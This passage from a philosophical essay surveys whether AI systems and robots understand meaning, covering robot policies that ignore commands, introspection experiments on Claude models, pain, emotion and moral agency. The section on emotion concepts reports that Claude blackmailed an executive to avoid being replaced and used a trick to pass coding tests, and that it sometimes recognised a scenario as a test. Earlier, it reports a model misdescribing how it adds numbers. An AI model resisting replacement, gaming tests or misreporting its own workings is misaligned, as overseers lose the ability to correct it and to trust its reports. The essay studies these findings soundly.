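Rewording the command hurt performance less, on average, than most of the other changes. To test whether this was because the policies understood the new wording, Fei and colleagues gave them no command at all. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before. They then asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the policies had learned to fetch the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup.

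Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the same habit more fully. Without any command, OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1 per cent of the LIBERO tasks and π0.5 completed 51.7 per cent. Both completed only about 10 per cent of the tasks where the scene is always the same and only the command identifies the task. When the researchers gave new commands in familiar scenes, π0.5 carried out 13.2 per cent of them and did the old task instead 60.9 per cent of the time.

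Fang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They compute the movement *a*₀ that a policy would make without a command and the movement *a*₁ that it would make with one, and then exaggerate the difference:

movement = *a*₀ + *ω*(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

Suppose the arm moves 10 centimetres left without a command, and 8 centimetres left when asked for an object on the right. The command has shifted the movement 2 centimetres in the correct direction, which is too little to matter. Setting *ω* to 3 triples the shift to 6 centimetres, so the arm moves only 4 centimetres left. The best version of this method raised π0.5's success on the new commands from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent, so in some cases the command was evidently shifting the arm's movement in the right direction, but not far enough.

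Extra training has had mixed results. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) changed where π0.5 had to put an object, and it failed all 260 attempts. After they trained it on a single new command, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, which they attributed to memorisation. When they trained it on five new commands and one old one, it succeeded on the new ones 28 per cent of the time.

Language affects what these policies do. When Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced commands with unrelated sentences in *Encoded but Not in Control*, π0.5's success on one group of tasks fell from 98 to 11.7 per cent. But when they asked two real robots for a different object that was in view and within reach, the robots picked up the right one in only 5.8 and 3.3 per cent of trials, and the original one in 74.2 and 90.8 per cent. Probes could still identify the requested object from the policies' internal activity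 but, as with language models, this did not show that the information controlled the policies' actions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-MOR* that adding distracting text to the command left two of seven policies with almost no successes, while the other five kept roughly 60 to 73 per cent of their usual success rate. One of the two was OpenVLA-OFT, which had done well with no command, so words can apparently disrupt its movements without directing them. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related fault in another policy, GR00T-N1.6, in which the word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was.

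Some newer policies score much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2 per cent on the reworded commands. But a reworded command still asks for the same task, so a policy that ignored the command could pass. *RoboSeed* (2026), which reports 83.9 per cent for a different policy, warns that its results do not show that the policy understands all variations in language. Asking for a different object is a better test, and the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed it.

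The training explains much of this, because each scene nearly always came with the same task and a policy gained little by using the command. A child who fetched the salad dressing every evening might also stop listening, but most children would notice a request for ketchup. The results also concern policies trained on a narrow set of demonstrations. A language model that plans in words and hands each step to a separate controller might do better, and researchers could test it in the same way.

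### How a model says it adds

Language models can at least answer when asked why they did something. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had actually combined a rough total with a separately calculated last digit. The method it described is the one schools teach, and the one people use to explain addition in the text the model learned from.

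The model was right that it was adding 36 and 59, but wrong about how it did so. Anscombe's kind of knowledge doesn't cover some of what goes on inside us, such as how our brains work out where to catch a ball. The problem is that the model confidently described a method it had not used, when it could have said that it didn't know.

People do this too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using common ideas about why anyone would make them. An onlooker who knows those ideas can give the same explanation.

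Someone who gives a false account of how they reached a decision may still have known what they were doing. The shoppers knew that they were choosing stockings and looking for the best pair. But their mistake shows that a sensible explanation is poor evidence of self-knowledge, in people or in models, when an outsider could have come up with the same explanation.

### Detecting a planted concept

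To get round this problem, researchers can change something inside a model and see whether its report about itself changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activity when someone asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might plant a "thought" in its activity, added the vector to that activity in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

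Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported detecting a concept. It had to report detecting a concept before it wrote the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. Planting a concept did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

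Most trials still failed. After Lindsey planted "ocean", for instance, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful answers included details about how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that the model may have invented those details.

Later research has found the same ability in models whose weights are public. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it to features that respond to a disturbance and switch off other features that would make the model answer "no" by default. Naming the concept depends largely on separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits a finding in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models often detect that a concept has been planted but guess the wrong one. Before developers trained it to act as an assistant, one model claimed to notice a planted thought about 40 per cent of the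 time, whether or not there was one. After that training, it no longer reported planted thoughts when there were none.

Models may be better at this than their answers suggest. When researchers weakened the assistant version's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly reports that signs of detection appear in a model's middle layers and fade before it answers.

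It is less clear what the models are detecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they planted no thought and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported a planted thought in these trials. Even when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably tell altered prompts from planted thoughts. The models may therefore be detecting only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might have done better.

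They also argue that passing would not be enough to show understanding. A system could follow a simple rule and print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high. It would often be right without understanding its own state.

Even perfect detection would differ from what Anscombe described, because noticing a strange thought is a kind of observation. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to what she described. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but supplied the model's answer himself, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the supplied answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Planting the concept afterwards had no such effect.

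The model's answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared, not only on the conversation it could read back. This is modest evidence that a model can use what it was about to say to judge whether it meant a word, because comparing an earlier prediction with the word that followed might be enough to produce this result. The invented reasons also resemble those given by Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

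### Having something at stake

Some philosophers think all these tests leave out what matters most. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people understand their surroundings through their bodies and needs. We see a chair as something to sit on because our knees bend and our legs get tired. A program without a body would need a list of facts about chairs, then more facts to tell it which of those were relevant, and so on without end.

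Dreyfus was mainly criticising programs with hand-written rules. Language models have since learned to talk sensibly about chairs without anyone writing rules for it, which counts against the idea that no machine could do so without a body. The robot policies fit his view better, because they had learned movements that worked in one arrangement of objects and could not adapt when someone moved the bottle.

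John Haugeland said in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that understanding even an ordinary story can require a sense of what it is like to have a life that can go well or badly. A reader who has never had anything to lose might know that a character is ashamed but not understand why the shame matters.

Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the way living things sustain themselves, turn this into a general claim. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium has to eat to survive. *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (Parthemore and Whitby, 2012) quotes the cognitive scientist Jordan Zlatev's version, that "only living systems are capable of meaning", because only life brings intrinsic value with it. The enactivists take their account of life from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described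 a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts and its own boundary. A robot dog doesn't fit this description, because its shell is made in a factory, whereas a cell rebuilds its own membrane.

One reply is that AI systems no longer just process words. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to change how they act. A software agent that runs a test and tries another repair when the test fails fits this definition, as does a robot that learns from dropping a cup. These systems pursue goals and use the results of their actions to correct mistakes. If meaning requires only that a system's actions can succeed or fail, they seem to meet the requirement.

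But the reply leaves out why success should matter to the system. The customer suffers if the bill is wrong, but the software agent doesn't. A reward signal makes some actions more likely in future, but that doesn't mean anything good has happened to the system. A robot that has to keep its battery charged is a little closer to an animal, but it can sit with a flat battery for a year and work again once recharged, whereas a dog left without food for that long would die.

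A system may not need stakes like these to know what it is doing. A bored worker packing boxes may not care whether they arrive, but he knows that he is packing boxes and why. An enactivist can answer that he cares about his wages, and that he could never have learned what packing was for if nothing had ever mattered to him. People may come to understand what they do in this way, but that doesn't show it is the only way.

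It is also unclear why keeping oneself going should produce meaning. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but nobody thinks the wax means anything to the flame. Enactivists can reply that a flame, unlike a bacterium, doesn't make its own boundary and can't search for more fuel. But they still have to explain why those abilities produce meaning and a software agent's abilities don't.

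Parthemore and Whitby do not require life to have DNA or to have evolved, so a machine that continually rebuilt itself could count as alive. Today's software agents would not count, however well they report on their work, because people supply their goals and keep their computers running.

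## Whether understanding happiness or pain requires feeling them

While enactivists think meaning depends on life, other philosophers think it depends on *feeling*, or conscious experience. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. If meaning does depend on feeling, a robot dog that felt nothing could not understand the word "happy", however well it responded to a happy owner.

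Some people think that a system without experience can't understand any word, whether "Tuesday" or "pain". Others think that experience is necessary only for understanding words for feelings, so a system without it could understand arithmetic but not grief. Still others think that a system could understand even "pain" without ever having felt anything.

### Tying all meaning to consciousness

Searle came to defend the stronger view. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he pointed out that we always think of a thing in some particular way. A man who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same substance. He would reach for the same glass either way, and Searle argued that no facts about his behaviour or neurons could settle which he wants. The answer depends on how he consciously thinks of what he wants. Searle concluded that a state has original meaning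 only if it is conscious or could become conscious. On this view, a sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France because she could bring the belief to mind, but a brain process that could never become conscious isn't about anything.

The man's wider behaviour does reveal a difference, since he might refuse a bottle labelled "H₂O". Searle would reply that the refusal is only evidence of how the man thinks and doesn't make it true that he thinks that way. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that consciousness makes it true. It might instead be true because of the organisation that makes him refuse the bottle. The sleeping woman is also an awkward case for Searle, because his view makes her belief's present meaning depend on an experience she might have later.

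Harnad's position on whether understanding requires feeling is less clear. Masi (2024), in *No Qualia?*, quotes him contrasting "inert words on a page" with "consciously meaningful words in our heads". Yet Harnad treats the grounding of symbols as a separate problem from why brain activity comes with experience, and he proposes to ground words by giving AI systems senses and movement.

Masi thinks Harnad should have gone one step further and required *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, such as the bitterness of coffee. Without them, Masi argues, giving a language model a camera would only add a dictionary of pixels to its dictionary of words. Someone can learn all the chemistry of water and still not grasp wetness until they touch some. Masi extends this to words like "justice", which name nothing we can touch, arguing that grasping a thought also has a felt quality.

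Masi's best evidence comes from Project Prakash, which treated children in India who had been blind from birth. When children aged 8 to 17 gained their sight, they struggled to visually recognize objects they knew by touch. They improved within days and had almost fully acquired the ability within months. Masi takes this to show that meaning comes from connecting different kinds of experience.

But a robot with a camera and a touch sensor would also have to learn which images go with which shapes, whether or not it felt anything. The children had to learn a connection, but the study can't establish whether it had to be between experiences. They could also see the objects before they could recognise them, so experience was not enough for understanding. Masi accepts that it was not enough, and asks what knowledge a bare sensation of sourness could give someone who had no idea what a lemon was.

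Masi also accepts that people born blind understand talk of colour, as the study of bananas and stop signs suggests, and credits this to their other senses. On this view, a person must have experienced something to understand a word, but not necessarily the thing it refers to. The view is very hard to test on people, because everyone who has learned a language has had some experience.

### Mary and pain

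The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist named Mary who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson used the story in 1982 to argue that the physical facts are not all the facts, a conclusion he later gave up. With pain in place of colour, it becomes an argument about meaning:

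1. Mary has never been able to feel pain, but she knows every physical fact about it, including everything that people in pain say and do.
2. When a treatment lets her feel pain for the first time, she learns what pain is like.
3. Nobody fully understands the word "pain" without knowing what pain is like.
4. Therefore Mary did not fully understand the word "pain" before her treatment.

A language model that felt nothing would be where Mary was before her treatment, though with less knowledge.

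David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that Mary gains no new fact, only new abilities, such as being able to imagine and remember the experience. Their reply may defend the claim that all facts are physical, but if understanding is an ability, someone who, like Mary, can't imagine pain doesn't fully understand the word.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Before her treatment, Mary could diagnose a slipped disc, choose the right painkiller and notice when a patient was pretending. When a patient told her "the pain is worse at night", they would both be talking about the same thing. A comparison from Wittgenstein supports this. Suppose everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could still use the word together even if the boxes all contained different things, or one were empty, so the contents would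 have no part in what "beetle" means. Similarly, nobody can compare their own pain with someone else's, yet we teach children the word "pain".

The comparison shows that people can share a word without comparing what they feel. It is less convincing as proof that feeling contributes nothing, because a child who learns "pain" after falling over is usually in pain at the time. A modest version of the third premise still holds. Mary could understand a lot about pain, enough to use the word correctly, without knowing what about it makes people want it to stop.

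### Understanding without experience

Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Masley uses Ned Block's distinction between *phenomenal consciousness*, or feeling, and *access consciousness*, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. If someone burns their hand on a pan, the pain they feel is phenomenal consciousness. They have access consciousness of the burn because information about it reaches their speech, memory and planning, so they can say where it hurts, remember to use a cloth next time and look for cold water. Masley holds that where understanding does need consciousness, it needs only access consciousness, and that current AI models can have this. Masley does not argue that they feel anything.

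Masley blames the opposite view on "folk-Cartesianism", a mistaken picture of the mind in which a conscious observer sits inside us and holds all our mental abilities together. Ordinary reading gives some support to this diagnosis, since someone who reads "she fished from the bank" thinks of a river without consciously rejecting the financial kind of bank. A defender of the opposite view can reply that the reader is still conscious of the result, even if not of the process that produced it.

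Brain damage can separate the two more sharply. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, but can guess far better than chance where in that area a light flashed. Information can evidently guide an answer without any reported experience. However, they usually have to be asked to guess, and they don't use the information as freely as they use what they see. This limitation fits Masley's view if it comes from the lack of access itself, and fits the rival view if they lack access because they lack the experience. Access and experience nearly always go together in people, so human cases rarely decide between the two views.

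The word "mostly" also allows pain to be an exception. Even if someone can understand a sentence about fishing without relying on experience, they may not be able to understand "agony" that way.

### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are in a position close to Mary's, because they never feel pain when injured. According to MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, they can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but can't sense that a hot drink is burning their tongue. Young children with the condition may have wounds from repeatedly biting their fingers.

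In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues examined how people born unable to feel pain judge pain in others. Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) describes the tests. Twelve patients and a large comparison group rated, from 1 to 10, how much various events would hurt, including a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the comparison group's, and they saw pain in faces about as readily.

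The patients and the comparison group watched video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder falling on his back and a boxer badly hurting an ankle, without seeing the injured people's faces or hearing them cry out. The patients gave significantly lower pain ratings than the comparison group, their ratings varied more, and they found the clips less upsetting. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but the comparison group showed no such link.

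The patients' lower rating is a mistake only if the comparison group was right, and nobody measured how much the boxer's ankle hurt. But people who have twisted an ankle are probably better judges. The difference between the tests makes sense if the patients had learned about pain mostly from what people say and how they look. People often say that drilling hurts, but nobody had told the patients about this particular fall, and they had no painful falls of their own to compare it with. Written questions may therefore be a poor test of a language model's grasp of pain, since never having felt pain made no measurable difference to how the patients answered them.

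Danziger and colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 patients who had never felt pain and 13 other people as they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that two areas associated with pain, in the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Many researchers had thought that these areas respond because we simulate the other person's pain with our own pain circuits, but that doesn't explain the patients' response. Danziger's team suggested that the areas respond to how distressing the sight is.

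Greater activity in these areas was associated with more bodily arousal in the comparison group, but not in the patients. Empathy scores were associated with activity in regions along the brain's midline that help people take someone else's point of view, but only in the patients. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Danziger said that the patients' empathy is "far from automatic" and that they may be relating physical pain to emotional pain they have felt.

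de Vignemont and Jacob, in *What Is It like to Feel Another’s Pain?*, offer a way to describe what the patients have and lack. Pain has a bodily side, the throbbing in a particular place, and an emotional side, which is how unpleasant it is. On their account, empathy for pain consists in imagining the unpleasantness, and this differs from merely believing that someone is in pain. The patients have known grief and distress, so they could imagine the unpleasantness without having felt the throbbing. A system with no feelings at all could form only the belief.

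Patients who have never felt physical pain are strong evidence against the simple idea that understanding "pain" requires having felt it. They also suggest that experience helps us judge cases that nobody has described to us. But these patients have other feelings, so they are not evidence about a system that has never felt anything. The same limit applies to people with psychopathy, who come up in debates about moral words and also have some feelings.

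### Emotion concepts in Claude

Researchers can at least look for what a language model has in place of such experience. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They then derived a vector for each emotion from the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, much as Lindsey had done for concepts such as bread, and removed patterns that were common in unemotional text.

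The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one message, a user who felt "really great" after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active just before the model's reply. The user had expressed no fear, so the model was responding to what the number meant.

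The researchers next tested whether the vectors affected the model's choices. They asked it to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity rated *d* points above its rival is:

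chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would choose that activity about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

Two further experiments put the model under pressure. In one, it played an AI assistant at a fictional company that was about to replace it, and it found out that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the other, it had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could, but a trick would pass the tests. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model blackmailed the executive or used the trick when the researchers slightly changed two of the vectors.

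| Change to the model | Blackmail | Trick to pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| "Desperate" added | 72 | 100 |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| "Calm" added | 0 | 0 |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66 | 100 |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the released one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so negative emotions did not always make the model behave worse. When the researchers added "desperate" in the programming task, the model cheated more but wrote nothing that sounded desperate, so a reader could not have identified the cause from its tone.

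Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and describe how they differ from human ones. The vectors mostly followed whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers trained another probe to look for a lasting mood and found no convincing sign of one, though the model could look back at earlier text and bring the same emotion up again. The model also has no racing heart or stress hormones, and it used the same vectors for itself, the user and characters in stories.

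The researchers conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence what it does. They do not conclude that it feels anything, and they say their work does not address whether an AI system could.

That caution is right. A novelist can write a desperate character without being desperate, and the model may be doing something similar when it produces the words of an assistant. The vectors still matter, because this character also writes programs and sends emails. We also can't cite Claude as proof that a system can understand desperation without feeling, since we would have to know that it feels nothing. The experiments support the narrower claim that much of what people know about desperation, such as what brings it on and what it drives people to do, can be learned from text and can guide a system's behaviour.

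### What would have to be true of the dog

Suppose engineers gave the robot dog a language model with a state for "happy". To represent its owner's happiness, that state would have to respond to its different forms, from a laugh to a quiet evening with a book. It would have to guide the dog's behaviour, so that the dog brought the ball when she was cheerful and left her alone when she wasn't. It would also have to be able to be wrong, for example by registering happiness when she smiles politely at bad news. The dog could meet all these conditions without being happy, just as a vet can recognise a dog's pain without being in pain.

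A state that functioned as happiness would have to meet different conditions. Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, list what usually makes up an emotion. For example, someone who is afraid feels uneasy, has a pounding heart, wants to run, takes the situation to be dangerous and cares about staying safe. For happiness, the robot dog would need goals of its own, a way of registering that things were going well for those goals, and a tendency to put continuing what it was doing ahead of most other things. Its wag would also have to depend on that state.

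A stored value like Aibo's functions a little like happiness, since it competes with other drives for control of the robot. But if a stroke only adds 25 to a number, nothing in the robot represents the stroke as good for any goal. Claude's vectors function more like happiness, because they change which activities the model prefers. They still don't belong to the model in the way a person's happiness belongs to that person, because the same vector represents anyone's happiness.

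Having a concept of happiness is neither necessary nor sufficient for being happy. A dog can be happy without the concept, and a robot could have an excellent concept of happiness without any internal state that functions as happiness.

Whether a robot with such a state would really be happy depends on what happiness is. Díaz and Blatter note that philosophers disagree about which features make up an emotion and which only accompany it, and that feeling may not be essential. The robot would be happy if happiness is defined by what the state does. If happiness has to be felt, philosophers disagree about what else the robot would need. Chalmers would ask whether it had the right causal organisation, Searle whether it had the same causal powers as a brain, and an enactivist whether it was alive. Winfield, who doubted the distinction between real and "as if" feelings, still thought that programming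 the behaviour would not be enough.

For some purposes we needn't settle this. Díaz and Blatter imagine a robot that frowns and then attacks whoever is nearest. Anyone who sees it frown should back away, whether or not it is angry. Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, go further and propose replacing the question "Can robots have emotions?" with whether robots can coordinate emotionally with people. Researchers can study that by experiment, and Damiano and Dumouchel think the answer is yes. The new question is useful for someone designing a companion robot. But an owner who wonders whether her dog is happy usually wants to know what the dog feels, and she and the dog could coordinate perfectly even if it had no experiences.

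## Whether moral reasoning needs a grasp of meaning

A system that doesn't know what "pain" means might still be useful to a vet, but it may not be able to tell right from wrong. Stahl (2004) argued in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* that it could not, and concluded that computers were not moral agents, meaning beings that can act rightly or wrongly and reflect on what they do.

To give computers their best chance, Stahl considered only theories in which moral statements can be true or false, because a good judgement then need not depend on the judge's personal qualities. Utilitarianism, for example, says we should do whatever produces the most good overall, and a computer could do the calculations faster than a person. A computer might also run part of Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could act on the same rule. If everybody lied, nobody would believe anyone, so lying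 would stop working. A program might detect that sort of contradiction. A computer would also be impartial, since it has no emotions to sway it.

His argument against computers has three premises:

1. Moral judgement requires information about the situation and about the norms that apply to it.
2. Information is data with meaning.
3. Computers process data without grasping its meaning.
4. Therefore computers cannot make moral judgements, and so cannot be moral agents.

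### An old lady on the pavement

In Stahl's main example, a man pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. That description doesn't settle whether the push was wrong. He may have been saving her from a reckless skater, she may have asked him to push her, or he may have wanted a lorry to kill her. It may also matter whether she got across safely, whether a bird startled him, and whether he had taken drugs that impaired his judgement. The colour of her coat almost certainly doesn't matter, unless he pushed her because of it.

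New facts about an act can reverse our moral judgment of it more than once. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe someone who breaks a promise, which seems wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, so it seems right, and later that it led to many more deaths, so it seems wrong again.

Whether a fact counts for or against an action can depend on other facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. Similarly, if an old lady asks someone to push her, her request is a reason to do it if they are rehearsing a film stunt, but hardly if she wants to die.

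Twenty yes-or-no facts about the push would allow more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and nobody can say in advance that twenty facts are enough. Stahl concluded that no algorithm can decide beforehand which facts are relevant. He thought people can decide because they are in the situation and know what it means.

He was right that nobody could write out all the rules. But a program may be able to learn from examples how to pick out the relevant facts, without having a list of them. In a language model, for instance, the word "skater" can change how the model processes "pushed". People can't list everything that might matter either, but they usually recognise it when it comes up.

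However, the writer of a case has already selected the relevant facts for the model. A statement that a man pushed an old lady because a skater was coming leaves out irrelevant details such as her coat. A robot watching through a camera would have to make that selection itself. The robot arms that reached for the soup when researchers asked for tomato sauce failed at a far easier selection, so Stahl's example is still a serious problem for robots.

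### Data and meaning

Stahl took his definition of information from textbooks and admitted that it is simplistic because it leaves open what meaning is. Engineers also use "information" in Shannon's sense, which has nothing to do with meaning. For example, a program could rank emergency calls using data that reliably track how badly people are hurt, and send ambulances to the right places using only information in Shannon's sense. The argument was supposed to establish whether such a program also needs information in Stahl's sense.

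Stahl could reply that the program isn't making a moral judgement, because people decided that the worst injuries should come first. This reply is reasonable, but it would limit his argument to systems that have to work out for themselves what matters.

The premise that computers don't grasp meaning was easier to defend in 2004. Stahl inferred from Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use that a computer would have to take part in using and developing a language to grasp meaning. He noticed that this seems circular, since nobody can join in moral conversations without understanding them, or come to understand them without joining in. Children get past this problem by growing up among people who talk to them and correct them. Stahl thought a computer would need to go through a similar process, and would also need an ability to learn, a body, emotions and a way to deal with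 others as an equal.

Language models now meet part of this description. They learned from an enormous amount of moral argument, advice and gossip, people discuss moral problems with them, and developers use people's reactions to train them further. But most have no body, and few people treat them as equals. Stahl did not show that everything on his list was necessary, but he correctly expected that programmers would not be able to give a machine a grasp of meaning by writing top-down rules.

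Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Stahl's view of computers held for GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, which had learned from text. They called it a Chinese room that could write at length about ethics without knowing what its words meant. Part of their evidence was that it failed at arithmetic with large numbers, which suggested it had only memorised answers. That evidence is out of date, since AI systems now prove new theorems, but Bennett and Maruyama also drew a distinction that applies to any model.

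Let *S* be all possible situations and *R* all possible responses. One way to behave ethically is to have a complete list of the acceptable pairs:

*D* = {(*s*, *r*) ∈ *S* × *R* : *r* is ethical in *s*}

Another way is to have a concept *c*, a statement that is true of exactly the pairs in *D*. An agent that copies from the list knows that a response is ethical but not why. Any real list would also leave out some situations, as LOOK-UP's table left out a fall of 2.5 seconds.

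A learner sees only some of the pairs in *D* and has to infer *c* from them. Suppose every justified push in its examples involves a skater. The rule "push people out of the way of skaters" fits all the examples, and so does "push people out of the way of serious injury". The learner would need the rule about injury to handle a falling roof tile. Bennett and Maruyama recommend choosing the most general statement that accounts for all the examples.

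Bennett and Maruyama also require the symbols in *c* to be grounded in the agent's own senses and movements. This requirement needs a separate argument, because a model could apply the injury rule to a roof tile it had encountered only in text.

### The Moral Turing Test

Stahl knew that critics might accuse him of assuming that only people can be moral agents, so he turned to a test that Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had proposed in 2000. The *Moral Turing Test* limits Turing's game to conversations about morality, and a machine that passes counts as a moral agent. Allen and his colleagues hoped the test would avoid disagreements about which ethical standards are correct.

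Stahl thought a computer was unlikely to pass the moral Turing test "any time soon". To hold the conversation the test requires, he argued, it would have to know what goes on inside moral agents, how people come to hold one another responsible, and what morality their society accepts. But he did not claim that computers could never pass. Establishing that, he wrote, would require showing that computers will never understand meaning, which "seems quite difficult". He also saw no good reason why a computer that passed the ordinary Turing test should fail the moral one.

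Language models have since passed the ordinary Turing test. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that people could tell GPT-4's moral evaluations from human ones, possibly because GPT-4's seemed better. A machine could therefore fail the moral test because its reasoning seems better than a person's.

Allen and his colleagues had anticipated this problem and suggested a comparative version. Judges would read about pairs of actions, one by a person and one by a machine, and say which was less moral. The machine would pass if judges did not choose its actions more often than the person's. This version removes the penalty for being better than people, but a machine that acted well overall could pass despite committing an occasional atrocity.

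Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test as good enough to establish that an AI system can act morally. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that it measures how well a machine talks about morally significant actions, not whether it performs them. A swindler can talk well about honesty, but a successful one usually also knows very well what honesty is. The objection is therefore strong if the question is whether a machine is good, but weaker if the question is whether it understands moral talk.

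A computer that passed the test would also pose a problem for Stahl's own argument. He expected computers to fail because he thought passing required a grasp of meaning. If one passes, either it grasps meaning or passing doesn't require that. Stahl did not commit to either answer, and said it would take another debate to decide what a pass meant for a computer's moral status.

### Whether happiness means anything to a robot

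In *The Robot, a Stranger to Ethics* (2012), the philosopher Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo argues that the aim of Aristotle's ethics is foreign to a robot without feelings. Aristotle held that ethics aims at a good life, which is a happy one. People achieve it by acquiring virtues such as courage and by developing practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. Ruffo cites Arkin, who argued that military robots could behave better than soldiers because anger and frustration would not cloud their judgement. Ruffo replies that a robot without feelings can't be well or badly off, so happiness means nothing to it, and that it has "no life, neither good nor bad, but only a period of use".

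For Aristotle, happiness was a whole life of acting well, which is more demanding than the lasting state of well-being and satisfaction that Ruffo describes. He denied that an ox or a horse could be happy, and would have said the same of a dog. By his standard, even a robot that felt pleased would not be happy.

But Ruffo's argument concerns only the robot's own happiness. A nurse who had given up hope of being happy could still see what would improve her patients' lives, and do it. A utilitarian would add that morality aims at everyone's happiness, which an agent could promote without having any of its own. Ruffo gives a good reason to deny that an unfeeling robot could be virtuous in Aristotle's sense, but a weaker reason to deny that it could work out what a virtuous person would do.

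Ruffo denies that too, and asks how a robot could tell why a baby is crying. It could check whether the baby was hungry, dirty, tired or in pain, but might not understand that the baby was frightened or missed a favourite toy. Ruffo also doubts that a robot could judge as well as King Solomon did in the Bible. When two women claimed the same baby, Solomon proposed cutting it in half, and gave it to the woman who withdrew her claim to save its life. Ruffo argues that Solomon's solution took imagination and emotional intelligence, while a robot only selects among answers that people have programmed into it.

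The claim that answers are entered in advance is true of the Emotional Dog, whose programmers wrote every response, but not of systems that learn, such as language models. A model could suggest that the baby has lost a toy because people have written so much about crying babies. It could also tell Solomon's story, but that would be poor evidence of wisdom, since the story is almost certainly in its training text. Ruffo's point about empathy is harder to answer, because a system could suggest the lost toy without caring that the baby was upset.

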